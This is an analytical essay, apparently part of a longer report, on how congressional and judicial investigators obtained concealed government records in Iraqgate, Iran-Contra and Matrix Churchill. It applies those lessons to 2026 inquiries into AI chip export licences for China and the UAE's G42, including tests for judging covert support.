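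### Edited answers

An edited answer is harder to challenge than a refusal because the recipient may not notice that anything is missing. Congress did not know that the letters approving farm credit for Iraq left out some agencies' objections. GAO published a full account in December 1993, more than five years after two members of the advisory council had argued for a lower limit, but it could not make anyone change the practice. It recommended that White House economic staff consider whether the council was still needed, and closed the recommendation as not implemented because an assistant to the president does not have to reply.

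In 1990 a House subcommittee asked the Commerce Department for a list of its export licences for Iraq. The department's inspector general reported the following year that officials had altered more than 60 of the 771 entries before handing over the list (published counts differ slightly). The most valuable licences were for trucks worth about $1 billion. Officials changed the description of these trucks from vehicles designed for military use to commercial utility cargo trucks.

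The subcommittee wanted to know what the government had believed when it approved the sale, and the original wording was the evidence of that. An official could argue that the new description was accurate, since such trucks can carry civilian cargo, but officials who thought an entry was wrong could have sent it unchanged with a note. Who ordered the changes remained in dispute. Gonzalez accused the White House as well as Commerce, and complained that an inquiry appointed by Barr had not interviewed Dennis Kloske, the former head of the export office.

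An auditor can guard against this by asking for the database as it stood on the date of approval and the log of later changes, and comparing the database with the exporter's copy of the licence. This precaution also applies to AI chips, because the totals that Congress published in November 2026 come from a summary that BIS prepared. Nvidia and AMD should have their own copies of every application and licence.

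### The CIA's letter to the Atlanta court

In September 1992, Christopher Drogoul, the manager of BNL's Atlanta branch, was awaiting sentence. Prosecutors maintained that he had deceived the bank's headquarters in Rome, and asked the CIA whether it had any information that headquarters had known what he was doing. The agency's lawyer replied on 17 September that it had "publicly available information" to that effect. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff could see that this reply was incomplete because they had read the underlying reports, at least four of which contained information that was not public.

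They had seen those reports because the committee had made a broad request months earlier. In June, after press reports and Gonzalez's accusations, it had asked for a chronology of everything the intelligence agencies had reported about BNL since 1983. The chronology arrived in seven weeks, and the staff then asked to read the reports it listed.

The CIA took three weeks to correct its letter. Its representatives first defended the letter as "a narrow response to a narrow question". The committee's leaders wrote to the agency's director on 29 September, and the next day the CIA told them it had found three more relevant documents. On 1 October the government stopped opposing Drogoul's request to withdraw his guilty plea. Judge Marvin Shoob granted the request on 5 October, writing that the CIA "continues to be uncooperative". On 8 October the agency's witnesses conceded that the letter had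 been incomplete and misleading, though they denied intending to deceive.

A Justice Department official had "strongly advised" the CIA not to change its answer. He admitted giving the advice but denied pressuring anyone, and CIA officials took responsibility for the answer. Justice officials also rejected a more candid public statement that the CIA had drafted.

The committee's staff took sworn statements from all 24 CIA employees they asked, and concluded that error and poor judgement had kept intelligence from the prosecutors. Their account of earlier events makes this plausible. The Justice Department did not ask the CIA for information until almost a year after the FBI raided the branch, and in its written request it did not ask whether Rome had known. Two Justice lawyers went to the National Security Agency to read its reports on 27 December 1990, left early because of snow and never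 went back. Lawyers in Washington and Atlanta each thought the other office was following up the intelligence.

Shoob had suspected something worse, that senior officials in several departments had shaped the case. The staff's finding addresses only part of that suspicion, because they did not examine records from the White House or the State, Agriculture and Commerce departments, which were outside their committee's remit. They listed the altered licences among the questions they left to others. Committees investigating AI chips have the same problem, because different committees oversee export controls, banking, intelligence and criminal justice. It would help them to agree early which committee will request which records.

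### Control over the investigator

Under a law then in force, an attorney general could ask a special court to appoint an independent counsel, a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department. The court appointed Lawrence Walsh this way in December 1986, less than a month after the administration announced that money from the Iranian arms sales had gone to the contras. In the Iraqi case, Barr told the House Judiciary Committee in August 1992 that he would not ask for an independent counsel.

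Shoob's criticism brought new demands from both judiciary committees, and on 16 October Barr appointed a retired federal judge, Frederick Lacey, under the department's own rules to advise him whether the case needed an independent counsel. By December Lacey had taken 30 sworn statements and reported that it did not. Gonzalez called the inquiry a whitewash and said Lacey had admitted to having too little time. The refusal still stood when the law on independent counsels expired that same month.

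Some of Lacey's work was still useful to Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence obtained the classified part of his report and all 30 statements, so its staff did not have to question the same people again. But the Justice Department had answered his requests for documents before it answered the committee's.

A government can also remove an investigator who is already at work. In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified an emergency so that 22 arms packages for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion, could skip the congressional review period. The State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, began to examine the decision. On 15 May 2020, President Trump told Congress that he was removing Linick, on Pompeo's recommendation. Pompeo denied that this was retaliation. He had declined an interview with Linick's office about the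 arms sales and answered written questions instead.

The office's staff finished the report and published it in August 2020, three months after the dismissal. The office found that Pompeo had followed the statute's requirements in certifying the emergency, but it took no view on whether an emergency had existed, since the statute does not define one. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the precision-guided bombs in the packages. Since January 2017, the office reported, the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were too small to require notice to Congress. These were worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, more than the disputed emergency packages.

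The report cleared Pompeo on the legal question, so the dismissal is weak evidence that he feared an adverse finding on it. The passages the department blacked out in the public version may be more revealing. According to an unredacted copy that reached the press, officials had proposed the emergency route in early April 2019, about seven weeks before Pompeo used it. That delay seems to weaken the claim of an emergency, although tension with Iran did rise in May.

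When an inspector general is dismissed, the staff usually stay, so a legislator should write at once to whoever takes over, asking which inquiries were open and whether the office has preserved its working papers.

### Secret papers in court

In a British court, a minister could withhold a document by signing a public interest immunity certificate, a formal claim that disclosing it would harm the public interest. Four ministers signed certificates in the Matrix Churchill case, which came to trial in October 1992. The three directors said the government had known what their machine tools were for and had licensed them anyway, and they needed its files to prove it. The certificates covered whole classes of papers, such as advice to ministers, whether or not a particular page was sensitive.

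The judge, Brian Smedley, read the papers himself and ordered the government to give the defence most of them, with some passages blacked out. This took weeks, whereas Parliament had gone almost four years without learning that the export guidelines had changed. According to Gonzalez, the several hundred papers released included reports from the company's own employees to British intelligence. Paul Henderson, one of the defendants, had been one of the employees who reported to it. Alan Clark's admission in the witness box then ended the prosecution.

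Ministers said that the law obliged them to claim immunity and that the decision belonged to the judge. The judge did overrule them, which gives their argument some support. But if he had accepted the certificates without reading the papers, a jury might have convicted men whose main defence was in the government's files. Michael Heseltine, the trade secretary, had been uneasy enough to have the wording of his certificate changed before he signed it.

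American courts have a different rule for classified evidence. A judge decides which secrets the defendant needs for a fair trial, and if the government will not release them, the judge can dismiss the charge. The executive can therefore end a case against its own former officials by refusing to declassify evidence. Such refusals ended the main conspiracy count against Oliver North and all four counts against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA officer whom Walsh had charged with obstruction and false statements. Walsh wrote that a trial on North's conspiracy count would have disclosed activities across the government. He was independent of the Justice Department but could not declassify anything himself.

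### Shredded papers, deleted messages and private notes

As the Iran–Contra affair came out in November 1986, North altered and shredded documents. He also deleted more than 700 messages from the White House's internal email system, and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, deleted about 5,000. According to Walsh, Attorney General Edwin Meese, who was conducting the first inquiry, did not secure the staff's offices even after learning that money had gone to the contras.

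Oliver North and John Poindexter deleted messages in November 1986 but seem not to have thought about the backup tapes that technicians kept. The messages survived on those tapes, and a presidential commission under former senator John Tower printed many of them in February 1987.

Investigators took much longer to get handwritten notes. Charles Hill, an assistant to Secretary of State George Shultz, had kept nearly word-for-word notes of Shultz's meetings, but investigators did not get the most revealing ones until 1990 and 1991. The notes showed that Shultz had known about the 1985 arms shipments to Iran, contrary to his early testimony. Shultz did not dispute the notes and said he would have testified differently if he had seen them earlier. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's notes also emerged late. George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the shipments took place, did not produce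 his diary until December 1992, although investigators had asked for such material in 1987.

Walsh obtained some of this evidence after the time limit for prosecuting what officials did in November 1986 had passed. He decided not to charge Shultz because there was reasonable doubt that Shultz had knowingly testified falsely. He did charge Weinberger, but Bush, by then president, pardoned Weinberger on 24 December 1992, before the trial.

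Congress had undermined other prosecutions by hurrying. In 1987 it gave North and Poindexter immunity for their televised testimony. Juries convicted both men, but appeals courts overturned the verdicts because the testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. A committee that wants a prosecution as well as an explanation should consult the prosecutor before offering anyone immunity.

Tim Scott has told Commerce to keep everything about Nvidia and Megaspeed. The cases above suggest that such a demand will work better if it names the assistants who take notes, personal phones and messaging accounts, and the system backups that departments routinely overwrite.

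### Publishing the chip licences

The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented its November 2026 release of the chip records as an exercise of its chairman's authority. According to RedState, the release also quotes the committee as finding that withholding the information was "contrary to the national interest". The law requires the full committee to make that finding, so a company that wanted to challenge the release would start with the record of the committee's decision.

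The records became public about six months after the date on the BIS summary, much sooner than most of the Iraqi papers did. The committee already had a list of applications by July, so it could decide to publish without first winning a dispute with Commerce.

The published records included details missing from the totals. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report that relays Reuters, the approvals covered 21 applications, which BIS had marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia had applied on 19 December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, about six times the number of Nvidia chips that BIS approved for Tencent. Publication also let RedState compare the names with New York Times reporting, which connects the would-be buyer New Century Lettall to relatives of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Nvidia says it never supplied New Century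 Lettall with H200s.

The release stops at 11 May and covers only two types of chip for China, so it would not show whether BIS had sent letters exempting a favoured foreign client, or what officials had said to one another about Megaspeed. The committee has turned to interviews for some of that information. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced on 17 November that Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel, Tim Teter, had voluntarily agreed to transcribed interviews with three committees.

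The two parties have since described Teter's interview very differently. The Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), focuses on Megaspeed. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter reportedly answered that one "must consider the possibility". Teter was speculating about someone else's motives, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

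Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, instead emphasised the government's charge on chip sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, he said Huang had told the committee that the January licensing rules were for the whole industry, while Teter had said that other companies had little part in them. Meeks also said that Teter had objected to an earlier plan to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from a weaker chip, the H20. A general counsel would normally put such an objection in writing, so the committee could ask Nvidia for it. The company might claim lawyer–client privilege, which Congress does not regard as binding on its committees. The full transcripts, unlike either party's summary, would settle what each witness said.

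### How long disclosure took, and which tools worked

| Record | When officials made or hid it | When it came out | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted White House messages | November 1986 | February 1987 | 3 months | Backup tapes |
| AI chip licences for China | December 2025 to May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 to 11 months | Committee decision |
| Altered licence entries for Iraq | 1990 | 1991 | About a year | Commerce's inspector general |
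| Handling of the Gulf arms waiver | May 2019 | August 2020 | 15 months | State Department inspector general's staff |
| Substance of the Iraq directive | October 1989 | By March 1992 | About 2½ years | Papers in other agencies |
| CIA reports on BNL's headquarters | From autumn 1989 | September and October 1992 | About 3 years | Gonzalez and Senate staff |
| Britain's relaxed export guidelines | December 1988 | November 1992 | Almost 4 years | Judge's order |
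| Credit agencies' objections over Iraq | August 1988 | Partly in 1990, fully in December 1993 | 2 to 5 years | GAO audits |
| Notes on the 1985 arms sales to Iran | 1985 | 1990 to 1992, to prosecutors | 5 to 7 years | Independent counsel |

The delays depend partly on when someone started looking for the records. Investigators were at work within days of North's deletions, but nobody outside the executive asked about the credit votes for two years. The table includes only records that were eventually released, so it probably makes disclosure look quicker and more certain than it is.

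Subpoenas work better on companies and banks than on officials, since a company risks contempt proceedings and bad publicity and cannot claim executive privilege. Audits are slower but good at finding what an edited answer left out, because auditors interview the people who wrote the drafts. Audits depend on access, however, and GAO has hardly ever used its power to sue an agency for records.

A judge can read a disputed document privately and decide within days whether it must be disclosed, which neither auditors nor most committees can do. But a judge can do this only in an existing case, which the government may be able to end. The British government's files on Matrix Churchill came out only because customs officers prosecuted the company's directors.

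Whistleblowers can be the quickest way to get withheld records. The FBI raided BNL's Atlanta branch within weeks of a report by two employees. Their evidence helped because the authorities wanted to act and could still seize the branch's records. Crypto AG's former head of research was also right about the company in 1977, but the secret lasted until 2020. Richard Barlow, who objected to what officials told Congress about Pakistan, lost his security clearance for a time.

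Congress is considering paying people who report smuggled chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS. The programme should help catch smugglers, but it is less suitable when BIS itself is suspected of tolerating the smuggling, as with Megaspeed. An employee who suspects this would do better to approach an inspector general or a congressional committee.

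A committee that has the records can decide quickly to release them, but the decision requires a majority. Mast's Republicans published records that embarrassed a Republican administration, which a committee will not always do. A senior minority member who has obtained licensing information cannot release it alone, but can question officials about a licence in a closed session. Like the Senate staff who had already read the CIA's reports, that member will know if the answer is incomplete.

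## Deciding what the evidence proves: Iraq and the UAE's AI chips

Once an inquiry has its records, it must decide whether they amount to covert support. Five tests follow from the definition:

1. A dangerous capability, or the means of getting one, reached the client.
2. A state body helped.
3. The officials who helped knew the likely use.
4. They hid this from people legally entitled to know.
5. No innocent explanation fits the evidence as well.

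An inquiry can call a test met if documents or testimony show that it was more likely than not satisfied, failed if they show that it probably was not, and open if nobody has yet released the records that would settle it. Accusers tend to count open tests as met, and officials tend to count them as failed. Even meeting all five tests would not prove a crime, because a prosecutor would also have to show that a law forbade the help and prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

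Each transfer and each agency needs a separate assessment, because the same office may license one machine for a missile centre and another for a hospital. The third test requires more than awareness that an export might be diverted, since that risk exists with any dual-use export. Meeting it usually depends on a dated warning that reached the responsible officials.

For the fifth test, it helps to ask how often each piece of evidence would turn up under each explanation. Suppose an inquiry starts with a one in five chance that officials acted for private gain, or odds of 1 to 4. It then learns that they overruled their own staff. If corrupt officials would do that eight times in ten, and honest officials keen on an alliance six times in ten, the odds rise only to 1 to 3. If a message offering a licence in return for a payment would turn up four times in ten where there was a bargain and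 once in a hundred where there was none, finding one would raise the original odds forty-fold, to 10 to 1. Nobody can measure these frequencies, but even rough guesses show which documents are most worth trying to obtain.

### Gonzalez's case over Iraq

Henry Gonzalez argued that George H. W. Bush, as vice president and then as president, helped Iraq arm and that his administration covered it up. In *My Advice to the Privileged Orders*, Gonzalez (1992) told the House that farm credit had contributed to Iraq's arms build-up and its ability to wage war.

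Some of his best documents concerned the Export-Import Bank, whose staff regarded Iraq as a poor credit risk. MERIP, a Middle East research group, described them in 1992. In 1984 the State Department, the CIA director and Vice President Bush all lobbied the bank to finance an oil pipeline from Iraq to Jordan. The bank's board made a preliminary commitment of $484 million, although according to a note in the minutes the project would not be viable in peacetime. The pipeline was never built. In a 1987 memo, the State Department suggested that Bush call the bank's chairman about $200 million in short-term credit, and in May the board approved the credit against its staff's advice.

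Gonzalez found it hard to avoid concluding that a call from Bush had changed the board's mind. The memo proves that the State Department wanted the call. An inquiry would need a telephone log or the chairman's testimony to show that Bush made it and that it worked.

A secret State Department paper from May 1990 is also relevant to concealment. According to the paper, intelligence exchanges with Iraq had "waned" but still provided limited information on Iranian military activity. Yet in October 1991 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Iraq at the August 1988 ceasefire. Either someone misinformed the committee or it drew the wrong conclusion from accurate answers, and the paper doesn't show which.

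On export licences, Gonzalez relied on Paul Freedenberg, formerly the Commerce Department's chief licensing official. According to a Gonzalez speech reprinted in The Texas Observer (1992), Freedenberg testified that the National Security Council was no less eager to approve technology exports to Iraq after Iraq used poison gas.

The most serious allegation was that Iraq had used American credit to get weapons. Danner (1992) wrote that agents who raided BNL's Atlanta branch found evidence that Iraqi officials had diverted money and commodities to "third parties" in exchange for arms. He also reported that Iraq's foreign minister complained to Secretary of State James Baker about the investigation in October 1989, and that Baker then pressed the agriculture secretary to extend another $1 billion in credit.

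### Hogan's verdict

Bill Clinton defeated Bush in November 1992. Clinton's running mate, Al Gore, had called the affair a bigger cover-up than Watergate. The new attorney general, Janet Reno, told her aide John Hogan to get to the bottom of it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Nearly 20 prosecutors and investigators worked on the inquiry for 15 months, and the Justice Department published Hogan's 119-page report on 23 January 1995.

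Hogan wrote that his team "did not find evidence that U.S. agencies or officials illegally armed Iraq". He also found that politics had not subverted the earlier BNL investigation, and called the work of the Justice Department and other agencies largely thorough and careful. These passages appear in a column by the legal journalist Stuart Taylor, who is scornful of Gonzalez and of the newspapers that believed him.

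Hogan's verdict deserves considerable weight because the opposite conclusion would have helped his superiors politically. William Safire, a New York Times columnist who had promoted the charges, responded to Hogan's interim findings in 1993 by suggesting that Clinton had an unspoken bargain with Bush. An accusation cannot be disproved if the accuser treats every investigator who rejects it as part of the plot.

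There had been reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff noted that the Italian government had warned the American ambassador that indicting the bank's headquarters would harm relations. They also noted that prosecutors' first draft indictment, in January 1990, named no Iraqis or Italians. Justice officials testified that they had wanted the draft only in case the Atlanta employees tried to leave the country. On 29 May 1990 the prosecutors told White House and other officials that they planned to indict six Iraqi officials. Later that day a committee of senior officials decided to withhold the second $500 million of farm credit until the investigation ended, which would have been a surprising decision if anyone was protecting Iraq from the prosecutors.

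Hogan's verdict is limited because he chose not to spend the years needed to pursue every rumour, and because his main finding was about whether anyone had armed Iraq illegally. The matter was not tested at trial either. The judge due to hear Christopher Drogoul's case had ruled that the defence could not raise American policy towards Iraq, and Drogoul eventually pleaded guilty.

### Juster's arithmetic

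Kenneth Juster, a senior State Department official under Bush, defended the policy in "The Myth of Iraqgate" (*Foreign Policy*, 1994). He had an interest in the outcome, but much of his argument rests on figures that others can check. Taylor relays the argument at length in *Mediagate*.

Juster argued that Bush's farm credit reduced Iraq's cash. In fiscal year 1990, the only year in which the Bush administration extended new guarantees, Iraq received $392 million in credit and repaid $847 million of older debt, $455 million more than it received. Murray Waas, one of the reporters who made the original charge, called this reasoning specious.

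Whether Juster is right depends on what Iraq would have done without the new credit. The table leaves out interest and is based on the assumption that Iraq would have bought the same food anyway.

| Iraq's choice in fiscal year 1990 | Cash paid out |
|---|---|
| Take the new credit and repay old debts, as it did | $847 million |
| Get no new credit, repay old debts and pay cash for the food | $1,239 million |
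| Get no new credit, default on old debts and pay cash for the food | $392 million |

The credit saved Iraq $392 million if it would otherwise have kept repaying, but cost it $455 million if it would otherwise have defaulted. Juster assumes it would have defaulted, which is plausible because Iraq had threatened to. But in that case Iraq was repaying the old guaranteed loans only because it was getting new guarantees, much as the Agriculture Department's risk papers had suggested. Taylor concedes that the credit probably did save Iraq foreign currency in its early years, during the war with Iran. Juster's figures are therefore a fairly good defence of Bush, but a much weaker one of the programme as a whole.

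The Agriculture Department's audits found almost $2 million in kickbacks, whereas U.S. News & World Report had reported hundreds of millions. Nobody proved that Iraq bartered American grain for weapons. That is a reason for caution about Danner's report of evidence found in the raid.

Taylor also compares the American dual-use exports with Iraq's arms imports. Iraq received $500 million worth of these exports, only $75 million of it under Bush. Between 1984 and 1988 it imported more than $30 billion of arms, mostly from the Soviet bloc, China and Europe, so the American goods were worth less than 2 per cent as much. The Wisconsin Project (1993) likewise blamed the West as a whole, and German companies in particular. But price is a poor measure of danger. Anthrax cultures cost very little, and a few machines for a missile research centre may be more dangerous than a thousand trucks.

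Taylor writes that by early 1990 the administration had told Congress every detail of the policy except the wording of the directive, and that it sent Gonzalez the passages on Iraq in April 1991. MERIP reported a year later that the White House was still refusing to hand over the directive. Both accounts could be true if Gonzalez had received the passages but not the whole document.

Taylor is less convincing on what officials told Congress. He describes some of the disputed statements as literally accurate answers that avoided the question, and notes that the Clinton Justice Department found no basis for prosecuting anyone over the altered description of the trucks. This is a good answer to a charge of perjury, but in making it he concedes that legislators did not learn what they asked.

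### Jentleson's criticism, and what the tests show

One can think the policy harmful without believing in a conspiracy. The political scientist Bruce Jentleson argued in his book *With Friends Like These* that it was flawed in both concept and execution, according to UC Davis' *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Toward Iraq Failed in the 1980s*. Washington backed Iraq because Iran was their common enemy. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, also titled *With Friends Like These*, Jentleson argued that Washington naively expected Saddam Hussein to give up terrorism, help stabilise the region and play a part in an Arab–Israeli settlement. Instead Saddam increased his support for terrorism and threatened Israel, and Jentleson saw the Gulf War as a direct result of the policy's failure. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *The Real Iraq Scandal* took a milder view, arguing that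 leaning towards Iraq had been reasonable and that the mistake was to ignore its designs on Kuwait.

Gonzalez's critics and his supporters often argued about different transfers, and the tests give different results for each.

| Test | Guaranteed farm credit | Dual-use licences | BNL's industrial loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability moved | Indirectly, by freeing cash in some years | Met | Met; Iraq used some of the money for military technology |
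| American body helped | Met | Met | Not shown |
| Officials knew the likely use | They knew Iraq was arming; nobody proved that they knew of any diversion | Met for some buyers | Not shown before the 1989 raid |
| Officials hid it from those entitled to know | In part; approval letters left out objections | In part; officials altered entries sent to Congress | Not shown before the raid; the CIA misled the court in 1992 |
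| No innocent explanation fits as well | Failed | Failed for the policy, open for the alterations | Failed |

The licences come closest to covert support. Officials approved goods for military buyers despite warnings, and someone later altered the record that Congress had requested. A mistaken hope of moderating Saddam Hussein explains the approvals at least as well as a secret plan to arm him does. That hope does not explain the alterations, but embarrassment would, even if officials had committed no crime.

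Gonzalez overreached when he joined these separate failures into one conspiracy, and Hogan's report in January 1995 then made it easy to dismiss them all. If an aide had alleged only that Commerce gave Congress a false description of the trucks, the allegation would have been correct, and Hogan's report would not have refuted it.

### The UAE, G42 and World Liberty Financial

In the UAE case, a foreign official secretly bought a stake in the incoming American president's family business, and the president's administration later gave that official's company access to advanced AI chips. The fullest account is *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee. The staff oppose the administration and drew mostly on published press reports, so their report is a useful guide to that reporting but should not count as separate confirmation.

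Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, a firm associated with Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched this cryptocurrency company the previous September with Steve Witkoff and Witkoff's sons. By the time of the deal, Trump had named Witkoff as his Middle East envoy.

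According to House Oversight Democrats (2026), about $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Witkoff. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board.

| Date | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoon's firm buys 49% of World Liberty | 31 January 2026, from the Wall Street Journal |
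| 14 May 2025 | Preliminary agreement on chips for the UAE | At the time, from press reports |
| 2025 | Commerce staff advise against easing controls on the UAE | After the July 2026 rule, from Politico |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce authorises G42 to buy chips equal to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | At the time, from Commerce |
| 10 July 2026 | Commerce lets G42 buy advanced chips without licences | At the time, from Commerce |
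| April 2027 | G42's exemption expires unless Commerce renews it or G42 becomes a US company | Stated in the rule |

Accounts of the May 2025 agreement differ on its size. The House members wrote of 500,000 chips, a figure also used in a heading of the Senate staff's report. But the report's text describes millions of chips over five years, with a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, going to G42, so the 500,000 must be a yearly figure. The November licence covered about a third of G42's planned share for one year.

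The July 2026 rule went much further. According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, Commerce moved the UAE from lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical weapons and missiles to Country Group A:5, the group for Washington's closest export-control partners. Exporters still need licences to send the most advanced chips to most buyers in the UAE, but Commerce exempted G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies that operate there.

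A 17-word clause in the rule may require G42 to become a US company to keep its exemption after April 2027. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 would not comment on the clause, but said that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would "continue to operate in full compliance with all applicable requirements".

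### The warnings about G42

Politico reported from internal documents that Commerce staff had advised the administration in 2025 not to ease controls on the UAE, because doing so could make it easier for China to get sensitive American technology. The Russian site Mail.ru relayed the story. The staff's concerns included G42's unsecured systems, which outsiders could reach, its use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and executives at its partner companies who had worked for or done business with Chinese technology firms. Senior officials who received the reports, including Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly disregarded them. A former employee said the outcome had seemed settled in advance.

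*U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, relays the same Politico article in English. Kayhan is hostile to both governments, so its agreement with the Russian version is a check on the translation but doesn't confirm the facts. However, Kayhan refers to G42's "earlier dependence" on Huawei, while the Russian version uses the present tense. If G42 had already removed the equipment, that part of the warning was out of date when officials made their decision. The original memos would settle this.

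The most serious allegation is that G42 provided US technology that helped China improve its missiles. The Senate Banking Democrats say American intelligence officials reportedly caught the company doing this, but the headline of the Financial Times article they cite, from October 2025, refers to "UAE technology". If the technology was American, this would be a case of diversion and G42 may have broken export rules. A transfer of Emirati technology may have been lawful, though it would still be a good reason not to trust the company with chips. Either way, an inquiry would need the intelligence assessment itself, its date and its distribution list.

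In February 2026, the House members asked Commerce's acting inspector general whether Tahnoon's stake had influenced the licences, whether the decision came from the White House or Commerce, and whether anyone had formally objected. They also asked whether career staff had made the final decisions on the applications, which the members said was the normal practice.

### The official reasons and the denials

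Commerce justified the July rule by citing the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Officials and reporters have also cited the 2020 Abraham Accords and an Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE's ambassador said the change built on decades of dependable cooperation.

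The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler told a House committee in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives, and called the policy one of the administration's most significant achievements. His denial may not cover Witkoff, who co-founded World Liberty but was by then a government envoy, so an aide should ask Kessler about him by name. It also doesn't rule out instructions from White House officials who had no connection with the company.

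Support in a war is a reason to reward an ally but not evidence that the ally can keep a data centre secure, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute pointed out. Commerce's second reason does address security, but it contradicts what the department's own staff had reportedly advised. Senior officials may have had later evidence that G42 had improved, in which case the file should include it.

### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

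Some of that evidence may have come from a CIA officer. In 2023 the agency sent Jonny Gannon, a senior officer, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust Tahnoon and G42 with its technology, the Wall Street Journal reported. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI*, he became a link between the two sides. When American intelligence found problems with G42's Chinese connections, he reportedly hinted at them quietly to the Emiratis so they could deal with them. NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, reports that he worked under cover as an embassy official. G42 later said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment, and it let Americans inspect its data centres and check its staff.

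The hints resemble the tip-offs that Richard Barlow alleged American officials gave Pakistan, but they can be interpreted in two ways. If G42 responded by cutting its Chinese ties, Gannon was using intelligence to enforce Washington's conditions. If it only hid those ties better, he was helping it get past American scrutiny. Biden administration officials disagreed about this at the time. Supporters of his approach wanted to draw an important partner away from China, while critics thought he had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook the warning signs.

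This is the part of the UAE affair most like covert support, since an intelligence officer secretly helped a foreign company qualify for a dangerous technology. Whether it was covert support depends on what the CIA told the congressional intelligence committees. The agency could have treated this help as intelligence gathering or ordinary diplomacy, neither of which needs a presidential finding. Gannon left the agency in 2025 and now introduces American businesspeople to Emirati officials, so an inquiry should also ask when he began discussing his current work.

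### Weighing the explanations

Timing rules out some simple versions of each explanation. The Emirati campaign for chips began in the last two years of the Biden administration, which created a framework for supplying them under strict conditions. Tahnoon's later purchase of the World Liberty stake cannot explain either. The war with Iran began in February 2026, too late to explain the May 2025 agreement or the November licence.

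The Senate Banking Democrats list ten policies since January 2025 that benefited the UAE, but some are weak evidence of a favour. For example, Commerce withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule for every country, and chip companies everywhere gained. The licence for G42 and the July exemption are much better evidence, because Commerce gave G42 something most other buyers in the UAE did not get.

**Alliance and investment.** This explanation fits every step from 2023 onwards, with the war as the reason for the last and largest. Washington was also openly selling arms to the UAE. *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (CNA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States approved $1 billion of rocket guidance systems for what it called a key defence partner. One difficulty is that Israel fought in the same war but, according to Kayhan, does not have the UAE's new status. Another is that in August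 2026 it was unclear what the United States had received in return, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

Microsoft and OpenAI had planned data centres in the UAE and no longer need individual licences for the chips. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in several American AI developers. Ordinary lobbying by American companies that stood to profit could therefore explain some of the policy without any payment to the president's family.

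**The president's private interest.** Trump reported $263 million of income in 2025 from the sale of the World Liberty stake. In May 2025, MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon controls, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Senate staff's report cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family could earn about $30 million a year from the reserves behind that currency. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told Kessler that the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

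The purchase is strong evidence of what Tahnoon hoped to gain, but weaker evidence of why American officials acted. A client that had been lobbying for two years would probably try to buy goodwill even if it was going to get the chips anyway. The expiry date and the clause on becoming a US company also make a simple favour less likely, because they put Tahnoon's control of his company at risk. But the Journal reported that Emirati officials had themselves said G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. If a sale happens, an investigator should check who the buyers are and whether any have ties to the officials who will decide on the renewal.

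These explanations can all be partly true, so the fifth test is hard to meet. An official may sincerely believe that an alliance justifies a deal that profits his president's family. This is a good reason to have conflict-of-interest rules that do not require proof of motive.

| Test | Result for the chips | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capability moved | Met for access, open for quantity | The UAE has received some advanced chips, but authorisations are not deliveries |
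| State body helped | Met | Commerce issued the licence and the rule |
| Officials knew the likely use | Open | Staff reportedly warned of diversion to China, but nobody has shown that G42 diverted these chips |
| Officials hid it from those entitled to know | Failed for the decisions, open for the warnings | Commerce announced both decisions; nobody has published what it told Congress about its staff's advice |
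| No innocent explanation fits as well | Failed so far | Alliance, investment and commercial lobbying fit most of the sequence |

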